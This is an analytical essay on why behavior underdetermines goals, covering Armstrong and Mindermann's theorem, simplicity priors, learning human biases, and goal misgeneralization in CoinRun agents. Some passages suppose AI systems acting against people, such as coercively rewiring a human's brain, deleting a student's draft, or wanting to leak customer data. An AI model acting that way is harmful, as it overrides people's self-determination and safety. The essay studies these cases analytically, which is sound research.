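This works for every pair, including the intended one. The resulting guest hates coffee, loves getting wet, and is about as good at frustrating her own wishes as the intended guest is at fulfilling hers. When she forgets her umbrella, she gets wet, as she wants to, but only by accident.

| Explanation | Why she takes coffee | Why she leaves the umbrella after a second cup |
|---|---|---|
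| Intended pair | She likes it | She forgets it, and regrets it |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | No reason | No reason |
| Greedy planner | She wants to take coffee | She wants to leave it |
| Anti-greedy planner | It is what she least wants to do | It is what she least wants to do |
| Intended pair with both signs reversed | She dislikes it | She forgets to take it, and enjoys the rain |

All five explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so no observation can favor one over another. But they imply different ways of helping her. A waiter who accepts the intended explanation runs after her with the umbrella. If he accepts the greedy one, he lets her go. If he accepts the reversed one, he hides the umbrella on all the other rainy days and brings her tea.

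A person's complete policy includes what they would do after being manipulated, drugged or subjected to coercive brain surgery. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an AI system that can either leave a human alone or override the human's behavior, turning the human into a perfect maximizer of a reward function the system chooses. One explanation of the later behavior is that the human was rational all along and, in the altered condition, truly wants whatever they now pursue. Another is that the human's wants are unchanged and the system has overridden them. Most of us would think the second explanation far more likely.

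But the system may override the human even if it agrees. If it can pick a reward function that is very easy to satisfy, a small chance that this is what the human really wants may outweigh the expected loss. And if the human is less than perfectly rational, the system can gain without relying on that chance, by turning the human into a perfect maximizer of their existing wants. In the hotel example, this would mean operating on a guest's brain so that she never forgets her umbrella again. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination that would count against this. So even the correct split into planner and reward would not be enough to guide a system in treating somebody well.

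### How much shorter could the right explanation be?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a simplicity prior does not eliminate the degenerate pairs. Although these pairs look contrived, they have very short descriptions given the policy they have to explain.

Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so a pair that fits the policy cannot have a much shorter description than the policy has. Each degenerate pair can be described by adding a little to a description of the policy. For the indifferent planner, the additions are an instruction to ignore the reward function and a reward function that is always zero. For the greedy planner, they are a rule that gives 1 to the policy's action and 0 to any other, and an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as any pair that fits the policy can be.

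Describing behavior by a goal can make the description much shorter, but it shortens the degenerate explanation as much as the true one. "Play to win" is much shorter than a list of the right moves in every chess position, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that a reward function is usually a far more succinct description of a task than a policy. But Kolmogorov complexity measures the shortest program that produces the policy, and that program can contain a goal and a procedure for pursuing it. The indifferent planner can include a copy of the whole program. The resulting explanation describes a player who has no goal, yet makes exactly the moves that someone trying to win would make.

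The size of the additions depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has the one-character description "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages with a condition on four transformations. Three of these each turn any pair that fits the policy into one of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth reverses the signs of both parts of a pair. A language is c-reasonable if none of the transformations makes the shortest description of a pair more than c bits longer. They argue that c should be small for a sensible language, because the transformations need little more than applying a planner, finding a maximum and writing a minus sign.

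In a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits the policy (Proposition 7), because transforming the shortest pair into a degenerate one adds at most c bits.

Proposition 8 is that a pair and its sign-reversed counterpart differ in length by at most c bits, because reversing the signs of either one produces the other and adds at most c bits.

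Both propositions are correct, but they follow almost directly from the definition of a c-reasonable language, so how much they show depends on c. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that c be intuitively low enough and give no number. They treat two pairs as comparably complex if their description lengths differ by at most c bits. But a simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each additional bit. If c is 3, the prior can favor the intended pair over a degenerate one by at most 8 to 1. If c is 100, the limit is about 10³⁰ to 1, which would amount to certainty. The observer already has all the behavior, and it fits both pairs perfectly, so he has no further evidence that could outweigh even a modest preference.

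The simplicity prior still can't be relied on to pick out the intended pair, because there is no particular reason to expect the difference to favor it. A language with a built-in command for finding the smallest number, but none for finding the largest, would tend to give contrarians the shorter description. If a few bits of notation decide whether the waiter concludes that a guest likes coffee, that conclusion reflects the programming language rather than her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

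They also consider other measures of simplicity, such as counting a program's running time as well as its length, since a short program may be very slow. This seems to make the greedy pair more complex. To choose among ten drinks, the greedy planner looks up the reward for each one, and each time the reward function runs the whole policy to check whether the guest would take that drink, so the policy runs ten times instead of once.

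Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's source code. If the planner detects code of the form "1 for doing what this policy does", it can run the policy once and return its output. The indifferent planner does not need to do this because it never uses the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, and for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs it requires a somewhat different kind of planner from the one in the rest of the paper.

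Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone does not help, because zero is as simple as a reward function can be. Limiting only the planner fails too, since the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But one could then describe a guest who is indifferent in the morning and greedy in the afternoon, and adjust the hours until the planner and reward function are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think that the intended pair would be simpler than such a mixture. They also remark that most such proposals they have heard come from a desire to get around the result, not from a principled view of planners and rewards.

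### Is the right explanation longer than the useless ones?

Proposition 7 limits how much simpler the intended pair can be than the degenerate ones, but not how much more complex it can be. If the intended pair is also close to the minimum complexity, a simplicity prior is roughly neutral. If it is much more complex, the prior counts heavily against it. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that it is more complex, and they state this as Conjecture 9 in the final version of the paper.

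They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about when people are being rational. They do not define this formally, because an exact definition would probably solve the problem of finding the right pair. Their argument is therefore qualitative and relies mostly on psychology.

Psychologists have documented many systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann mention inconsistency over time, loss aversion (minding losses more than one values equal gains) and "hundreds of others", as well as forgetfulness, false beliefs and limited planning. A planner that makes all these errors in the right places needs a long description, but so do the degenerate pairs, because the policy they have to describe contains the results of the same errors. The number of errors therefore doesn't support the conjecture by itself. The intended pair is longer only if it also specifies which parts of the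 behavior are errors.

As an example of what this addition could be, suppose the guest pays more for her breakfast on days when she has just read out a high room number. Psychologists call this anchoring, and most people would consider it a mistake. Suppose she also pays more when the waiter smiles at her. Many people would say that she values friendly service, and others that he has manipulated her. The policy contains both facts in the same form, as situations in which she pays more, but the intended pair has to classify the first as an error and the second, perhaps, as a preference. The conjecture is, in effect, that no short rule can derive all such classifications from the policy. If one could, the classifications would add hardly anything to the length of the description.

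Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to believe this. They argue that judging whether a person is being rational is more complex than it feels. Even a judge who knows the person's policy completely has to make many choices that the policy does not determine. Past attempts to find a simple way to derive people's preferences from their behavior have also failed.

The appeal to past failures is the weakest of these reasons, since people have often failed to find short rules that turned out to exist. The argument about undetermined choices, which the breakfast prices illustrate, is better. But the conjecture could still be false. The shortest program for the guest's policy might already consist of a part that represents what she wants and a part that pursues it badly, divided roughly where we would divide them. Specifying the division would then take only a few more bits, and the intended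 pair would be nearly as short as the degenerate ones. Whether people are like this is an empirical question about minds, so we can't answer it with algorithmic information theory.

### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS published three reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. The reviewers read an earlier version, which presented what is now Conjecture 9 as a theorem.

The theorem used a function, B, that measures how far the agent's action in each state falls short of the action with the highest immediate reward. For the degenerate pairs, B is the same in every state, at 0 for the indifferent and greedy planners and −1 for the anti-greedy one. B varies irregularly for the intended pair, because a real person makes mistakes and gives up immediate rewards for later ones.

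Armstrong and Mindermann chose a constant C at least as large as the length, in bits, of the program for each basic construction. Describing a degenerate pair then takes at most 4C bits more than describing the policy. They assumed that describing the policy together with the intended pair's record takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, or over 500 bits more if C is 100. A program of at most C bits can compute both the policy and the record from the intended pair, so describing that pair must take over 4C bits more than describing the policy, which makes its description longer than those of the degenerate pairs.

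The proof is valid, but the assumption contains nearly the whole conclusion. One reviewer pointed out that the paper did not justify the assumption, and that the number 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work. The reviewer also noted that C had no upper bound and might be large. A large C would make the assumption very strong and weaken the paper's other complexity result.

This reviewer also objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret theorem, and that transferring it from corrupted rewards to unknown planners took little work. But the reviewer considered the insight about simplicity novel and important, and expected the central claim to hold. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer was convinced by their explanation of why the record would be complex and raised the score, but still advised putting less emphasis on the no-free-lunch theorem.

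Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims with very few supporting facts. The paper is about human irrationality but reports no experiments with people. The reviewer added that the usual methods of choosing among reward functions work well enough, even though they may not find the true one. That argument fairly defends using IRL to copy skilled behavior, but not using it to find out what somebody wants. The remaining reviewer was enthusiastic and saw the paper as a theoretical reason to build better models of human error.

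The final text answers some of these objections. It attributes the regret bound to Everitt and colleagues and no longer offers a separate proof. It replaces the theorem that depended on 5C with the conjecture and the argument from psychology, which reflect more accurately how much is known. It redefines the constant and renames it from C to c, but it still gives no numerical limit for it and still reports no experiment.

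The final paper also still contains an "Informal simplicity theorem", which states that some degenerate pairs have lower complexity than the reasonable one. That part of the theorem depends on the conjecture. The paper's abstract makes the more cautious claim that a simplicity prior cannot distinguish the true pair from others that lead to high regret. Proposition 8 and a small enough c are sufficient for this claim. A reader who rejects the conjecture still has to explain how a simplicity prior could distinguish the guest who likes coffee from the one who hates it and always acts against her own wishes, when their descriptions differ by little more than two minus signs.

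## Does a preference for simple explanations really fail, and what else could decide?

Armstrong and Mindermann's strong claim is that simplicity favors useless explanations over the right one. This claim depends on their conjecture, which is false on at least one natural picture of the mind. Their weak claim, that simplicity cannot reliably tell the right explanation from its reverse, does not need the conjecture.

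### If the mind really does run a planner on a reward

Let K(π) be the length in bits of the shortest program for the guest's policy, and K(p, R) the length of the shortest program that outputs a planner-reward pair. In these symbols, the two bounds that make the indifferent pair nearly as short as any pair that fits are

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(π) + b

where a and b are the small costs of applying a planner and of building one that ignores its input.

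Now suppose that the shortest program for her policy consists of a planner p* and a reward function R*, the ones most people would recognize as hers, plus an instruction to apply one to the other. A program that outputs the pair instead of the policy only has to divide this program in the right place, so

K(p*, R*) ≤ K(π) + d

where d is the cost of saying where to divide it. By the first inequality, no pair that fits can be shorter than K(π) − a. The indifferent pair is therefore within a + b bits of the minimum, and the intended pair is within a + d. If a, b and d are all small, the intended pair ties with the useless ones instead of losing to them. It may even win by a few bits, because the indifferent planner has to carry a copy of the same program with a wrapper around it.

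The size of d depends on how clearly the program is divided into parts. In a typical chess program, one part scores positions and another searches for moves, so it takes only a few bits to say which part is the goal. But if there are n equally natural ways to divide a program, picking one takes about log₂ n bits. For a million ways, that is about 20 bits, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one under a simplicity prior.

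People may well be untidy in this sense. A mature theory of the brain might describe dozens of interacting parts, such as drives, habits, self-image and attention, none of which looks like a reward function. Someone would then have to decide which parts to respect as wants and which to correct as failings, and comparing program lengths would not settle that.

The weak claim holds even if people are as neatly structured as chess programs, because reversing both signs still adds only a few bits. A defender of simplicity can reply that every good theory has a twin like this, which we can make by adding a pointless change and then a second change that cancels the first. Scientists ignore such twins because they are longer than the original, and the waiter could likewise ignore the theory that the guest hates coffee and always acts against her own wishes.

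This reply has some force, but it assumes that the version without twists is the intended one. If a hundred pairs lie within a few bits of the minimum, the shortest has only about a one in a hundred chance of being right, unless something connects being short with being right. A mistake also matters more here than in science. A physical theory and its double negation make the same predictions, so it hardly matters which one a physicist writes down, but the waiter would bring a different drink depending on which account of the guest he used.

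### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Critics of the simplicity argument also say that it proves too much. A physical theory can be treated as a pair of laws and initial conditions that together produce every event in history, E. This pair has degenerate rivals too. One has empty initial conditions and the single law "E happens". Another has initial conditions that list all of E and laws that do nothing. Both are at most slightly longer than the shortest program for E, so if the argument works for goals, Occam's razor should fail in physics as well.

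One answer is that physicists mainly want to predict E, and every pair that produces E predicts it equally well. The waiter in the theorem can already predict perfectly, but he wants to know the split between planner and reward because he intends to act on the reward and correct for the planner's mistakes.

This is only part of the answer, because physicists also ask what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether a missile would have flown if somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. The law "E happens" implies that posting them would have changed nothing. Physicists therefore need to separate laws from conditions too.

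A better answer is that physicists can observe the same laws acting on many different inputs, because each experiment sets up new conditions. A planner takes a whole reward function as input and produces a whole policy as output, and the guest has only one reward function. However many mornings the waiter watches her, he only learns more about a single policy, produced from a reward function he has never seen. To study her planner as physicists study laws, he would have to see what it does with several reward functions he already knew.

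### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Almost everyone who infers goals from behavior assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This assumption excludes the contrarian and the indifferent planner, which does the same thing whatever the reward function and so would score badly on most of them.

It does not exclude the greedy pair, in which the guest never makes a mistake. In his essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and predicts human behavior perfectly, yet still concludes that humans are fully rational. He writes that it "would not be wrong." To avoid this conclusion, an observer has to limit the reward function as well, for example by letting it depend on where the guest ends up but not on her individual actions.

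With limits like these, simplicity becomes useful again. Suppose a man says that he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives it in public and picks charities that achieve nothing. He may care about the poor and have a separate excuse for each fact, or he may want people to think that he cares. Many of us would believe the second explanation because it is simpler. We can rely on simplicity here because we have already ruled out other explanations, such as that he is trying to look as mean as possible and failing.

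Assuming near-rationality can mislead an observer because real mistakes are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline anyway. She probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. But an observer who treats mistakes as random noise can't rule out that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong specific bias can be worse. An observer who thinks she overvalues short-term pleasures may conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an AI system with this belief might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

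But a person's mistake can be informative if the observer knows which mistake it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent that can reach one of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational agent avoids the hole whatever the rewards are, so its behavior doesn't show which reward is larger. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Learning how an agent plans

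Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They knew this was impossible without assumptions, so they looked for weak ones.

Their first assumption is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It also does not rule out the sign flip, so they further assume either that the observer knows the true reward on some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

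They tested both on simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. An agent's steps sometimes failed and sent it sideways. Besides a rational agent, they simulated five biased ones:

- a naive agent that overvalues the near future and gives in to temptations it did not foresee
- a sophisticated agent that also overvalues the near future, but foresees this and takes a detour around the temptation
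- a myopic agent that plans only a few steps ahead
- an overconfident agent that expects the likeliest outcome too strongly and takes risks
- an underconfident agent that is too cautious

Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose its actions with Boltzmann probabilities.

The learner's model of the planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning method. Researchers can train such a network to behave like the demonstrator. They can also hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network's output matches the demonstrator's behavior.

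The first algorithm trains the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known reward functions, then infers the reward functions behind another 1,000. The second algorithm has 8,000 demonstrations and no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate simulated rational agents, uses that network to make an initial estimate of the rewards, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

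Shah and colleagues measured success by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function and counting how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their results over the agents without noise and the agents with noise gives the following picture:

| Method | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect rationality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
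| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, planner and rewards learned together from a rational start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning, assuming a rational agent | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The learned planner beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by about 10 percentage points with known rewards and by 7 without them. The gains were largest for the two noisy agents that overvalued the near future. With known rewards, the learner earned about 99 percent of the maximum for each, compared with 77 and 75 percent when it assumed Boltzmann rationality.

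But a neural network plans only approximately. For the rational agent, exact planning earned 98 percent of the maximum, and the first algorithm earned 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support this for the agents without noise, where learning did no better than assuming perfect rationality, and exact planning did better than either. The reverse is true for the noisy agents, where exact planning with the wrong assumption did far worse than the learned planners. The comparison leaves out an exact planner that allows for noise, which might have done best.

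The most telling result came from a version of the second algorithm that did not start from a rational planner. It earned about 3 percent of the maximum, whichever agent it was applied to, yet it predicted behavior better than the versions that recovered useful rewards. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72 percent of the rational agent's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version with a rational start. Exact planning, which found the best rewards, predicted only 26 percent. No method could score very high, because several actions are often equally good in these grids, but the theorem gives reason to expect this pattern. A flexible planner can fit the behavior without any help from the reward function, so its accuracy does not reveal whether the reward function is worthless.

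These experiments used small simulated worlds with one bias at a time, and Shah and colleagues name the lack of real people as a core limitation. Outside a simulation, it is also hard to know what someone's rewards are. An experimenter can pay people to win a game, but some of them will also want to finish early or look clever, and deciding that they want only the money is itself a judgment about their goals.

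### Asking people, and looking at how they decide

People often talk about their own mistakes, but what they say is also behavior. Suppose the guest comes back soaked and says that she meant to take her umbrella. The indifferent planner would produce that remark whatever her goals were, and the greedy guest says it because she wants to say it. The waiter will believe her, but her remark counts as evidence only if the waiter assumes that people usually know what they want and usually tell the truth about it.

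That is a mild assumption, and it brings in a huge amount of data, but people's reports about themselves are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, participants disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some of them changed their minds when the experimenters argued for the other answer. An observer who relies on such reports therefore has to decide which ones count, for example those people make when calm and well informed.

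Another approach is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who holds a full house against Bob. She will lose only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and Alice is rational under both, so assuming near-rationality does not help distinguish them.

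Anyone who could read Alice's decision procedure would know which version of her it belonged to. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half.

But the reader then has to know what the parts of the procedure mean. Armstrong and Mindermann's pseudocode labels Alice's cards and her chance of winning, while brains and trained neural networks have no such labels. One could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when we interpret other people's behavior in this way, we are already making a great many normative assumptions.

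de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes an assumption about the reward function instead. He argues that people care about far more than they can ever show in their actions, but that their values have a rational structure, so an observer can infer some values from others. If a guest wants to catch an early train, for instance, she probably also values a wake-up call that she has never asked for. This could stretch a little evidence a long way. It cannot supply the first few values, and anyone who starts with the sign reversed will carry the error through to the rest.

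### Success that would be surprising by chance

It is also possible to score each candidate goal by how unlikely the agent's success at it would be by chance, minus the length of the goal's description:

score = log₂(1 / probability of doing at least as well by chance) − bits needed to describe the goal

Suppose a guest walks through a hedge maze with 20 forks, each offering two paths, and goes straight to a coffee cart that only one route reaches. Somebody who tossed a coin at every fork would get there about once in a million attempts, or once in 2²⁰. With some plausible lengths for the descriptions, the candidates score as follows:

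| Candidate goal | Bits to describe it | Chance of doing as well with a coin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coffee | 5 | 1 in 2²⁰ | 15 |
| Take exactly these 20 turns | 20 | 1 in 2²⁰ | 0 |
| Stay away from the coffee | 6 | Certain | −6 |
| Nothing at all | 1 | Certain | −1 |

The score handles every kind of degenerate pair at once. The greedy explanation gains nothing because its goal has to encode the whole route. The reversed goal scores badly because the guest failed at it as completely as anyone could. A simplicity prior on pairs cannot do this, because it depends only on the total number of bits needed to describe the planner and the reward function, however those bits are divided between them.

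The score achieves this through the assumption that agents tend to succeed at what they want. If a guest wants tea but reliably ends up with coffee, the score will wrongly identify coffee as her goal. Repeated mistakes also cause errors. Suppose the forgetful guest takes her umbrella on 80 rainy days and leaves it behind on the 20 when she has had a second cup. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would have about a one in two billion chance of staying dry on at least 80 of the 100 days, so the goal "stay dry" gets 31 bits. The goal "stay dry, except after a second cup" fits all 100 days and gets 100 bits. Unless the exception takes more than 69 bits to describe, the second goal scores higher, and her forgetfulness is mistaken for a wish to get wet.

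The result also depends on what "by chance" means. Coin tosses are a natural choice for a maze, but for a game like chess, one might instead draw programs at random, favoring short ones. A program that searches for winning moves is short, however, so even perfect play would not be very surprising. The measure therefore needs to penalize computing time as well as length, and how heavily to penalize it is another choice that the agent's behavior does not determine.

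### How people manage it

People constantly infer what others want, and they often reach the same answer. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* suggests that these assumptions come from the machinery for empathy that evolution gave people, with which they model others as being like themselves. This machinery developed together with people's own goals and their ability to predict behavior, so using it to work out what someone wants also helps to predict what they will do. The resulting account therefore feels like an observation. Armstrong compares this account to the idea that Thor is angry, which people find easier to think about than electromagnetism, though it is much more complex for anyone without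 a human mind.

Armstrong concludes from this that a person's preferences are an interpretation others choose to adopt, not a fact about the person. A commenter, Veedrac, disagrees and compares preferences to temperature. We can use a scale that gives hotter things higher numbers or one that gives them lower numbers, and simplicity favors neither, but some things are still hotter than others. Veedrac adds that people really do have states of liking and suffering, and that a sufficiently knowledgeable observer could learn which are which. Armstrong replies that an outside observer would not describe humans as objectively having any specific set of preferences, and that it is enough for us to have them from our own point of view.

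Veedrac is right on one point. The theorem is about what follows from a policy, and there is more to a person than their policy. If liking something is a state of the brain, the coffee lover and the contrarian may differ in ways that no record of what they have for breakfast would show. But Armstrong is right that, in practice, a machine without human empathy would have to be told that these states matter and how to recognize them.

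The same applies to the people who build the machine. Suppose a company wants to remove clickbait, which we might define as content that people click on but would not, on reflection, want to see. The programmers collect examples, train a classifier and correct its errors until the results look right. At every step they use their own sense of what readers really want. This usually works because their readers are much like them, but the classifier may go wrong with unfamiliar material or with readers from other cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior.

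Nobody yet knows how many assumptions a machine would need. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set would be enough to infer the rest from plenty of data, and Armstrong guesses that a few will probably do, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. Shah and colleagues' experiment is encouraging, since starting from a rational planner raised the result from 3 to 86 percent of the maximum. However, the assumption that people are nearly rational is simple only to someone who already knows what rationality looks like. Shah and colleagues could write down a perfectly rational agent for the network to imitate in their simulation, but nobody can do that for a person's whole life.

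## Do the impossibility results apply to trained AI models?

A trained AI model has a policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it: without some restriction on planners, every goal is compatible with the model's behavior. But the theorem assumes an observer who knows the whole policy, whereas a model's developers have seen its behavior only on some inputs and mostly want to know how it will behave on others. People often confuse these two problems because "behavior does not reveal the goal" fairly summarizes both.

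### Interpreting a whole policy and extrapolating from part of one

If the observer knows the whole policy, only a problem of interpretation remains. The coffee lover and the contrarian always behave alike, so they differ only in what would be good for them and in what they would do if their planners changed. If the contrarian stopped picking the worst option, for example, she would switch to tea.

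If the observer has seen only part of the policy, the problem is extrapolation. Suppose the guest has chosen coffee every morning so far, but the coffee was always hot and the tea lukewarm. She may want coffee, or she may want whatever is hot. The waiter can learn a lot by serving hot tea and cold coffee once, because the two goals would then lead to different choices.

In one sense, developers have the whole policy, because they have the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for any input. But they can only check what the policy does one input at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible hundred-word inputs, and nobody will ever check more than a tiny fraction of them.

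A developer who worries that a model will leak customers' data faces an extrapolation problem. The customers are equally safe whether the model wants to protect their data or wants to leak it but always does the opposite of what it wants. The interpretation problem matters when somebody changes the planner, for instance by giving the model more time to reason or by training it further, because a model that wants to leak data might start doing so if it became better at getting what it wants. It also matters to anyone who wants to treat the model well, since they need to know what it wants.

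Simplicity is more useful for extrapolation than for interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy, so no observation could show that the simplest pair is wrong. An observer who extrapolates can pick the simplest policy that fits the inputs seen so far and test it on new ones. Like any scientific induction, this can fail.

### The coin and the wall

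CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. The agents learned to play well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

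Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent in a new environment but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, state the definition using two reward functions, R for getting the coin and R′ for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In the training levels, the agent's policy roughly matches the best policies for both R and R′. In the test levels, it still roughly matches the best policy for R′ but differs from the best policy for R.

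Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude program that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues' agents also missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have attracted them a little.

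Watching the agents in the training levels could never have shown which goal they had learned. Langosco and colleagues compare this to Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity, and the remedy is similar. When they put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to the coin wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make agents go to coins anywhere.

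Moving the coin did not show whether the original agents had learned to go right or to go to the wall. So Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it walked through and continued right. But training had also produced a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall. Two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so what counts as the agent's goal depends on which part is meant.

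In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training data fitted "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well, and neither goal is obviously simpler to a person. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that their particular network and training method make easy to learn. An observer using simplicity to predict an agent's goal therefore needs to know what is simple for that agent, which may require an experiment like this one.

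### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

A person who goes out without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, or may believe it will stay dry. Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions, because its behavior also depends on its beliefs.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem in isolation. Their agent has a world model (a set of beliefs about what causes what) and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer can measure the utility, for instance by checking whether a patient has recovered, but cannot see the world model. This is the reverse of the usual problem in inverse reinforcement learning.

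Bellot and colleagues connect the agent's beliefs to the data by assuming that the agent is grounded in its environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of every available decision there are correct. This is a reasonable assumption about an agent with plenty of practice. When something in the environment then changes, the agent is weakly predictable if the observer can prove that it will not take a particular decision, whichever of the world models that fit the data it has. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one.

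In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure is either 0 or 1. The patients belong to five equally common types, but the observer sees only their blood pressures, treatments and results. The system must then treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1. The table shows two world models that agree completely about the original patients. In cells with two entries, the first is the result of treatment 0 and the second is the result of treatment 1.

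| Patient type | Original blood pressure | Original results | Model A, pressure set to 1 | Model B, pressure set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails, works | fails, works | fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | fails, works | fails, fails | works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | works, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | works, works | works, works | works, works |
| 5 | 0 | fails, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
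| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

A system with model A will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and a system with model B will choose treatment 0. The models match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They can differ for the others because nobody has seen what happens to those patients at a blood pressure of 1.

Patients who had a blood pressure of 1 and recovered under treatment 1 made up 40 percent of the total. The 60 percent whose blood pressure was 0 might all recover at the new pressure, or none of them might, so the system may expect any success rate between 0.4 and 1 from treatment 1. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The advantage the system expects from treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the advantage it expects from treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as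 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Without any data, both lower limits would have been −1, so the observer has learned something. But both are still negative, so the system might prefer either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem turns this into a general test. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if the lowest success rate that the agent could expect from some other decision is higher than the highest it could expect from this one. If the agent has no further information about the patient, it will not choose treatment 0 when

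P₁(z and success) > P₀(z and success) + 1 − P₀(z)

Here z is the condition that the change imposes on everyone, and the subscripts show which treatment the patients had. P₀(z) is the share of patients on treatment 0 who met the condition before the change.

Suppose this share is p for both treatments. Then, among patients who already met the condition, the success rate of treatment 1 must exceed that of treatment 0 by more than (1 − p)/p. If 90 percent of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, a difference of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If only 40 percent did, as in the example, the difference would have to be over 150 points, which is impossible. The observer can't rule anything out if p is one half or less. Past behavior is a good guide when the new conditions were already common and one decision was clearly better under them.

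Experience in several environments narrows the possible beliefs further. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer doesn't know how the agent will interpret this, data from the old environment can't rule out any decision.

These bounds are strict partly because they allow world models that no competent doctor would believe. A system that has read medical textbooks has beliefs about blood pressure that don't come from its own patients. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten if the observer knows something about the causal structure. The bounds also depend only on what each treatment leads to, not on which treatments the system has chosen, so all the information about the agent's mind comes from the assumption of grounding.

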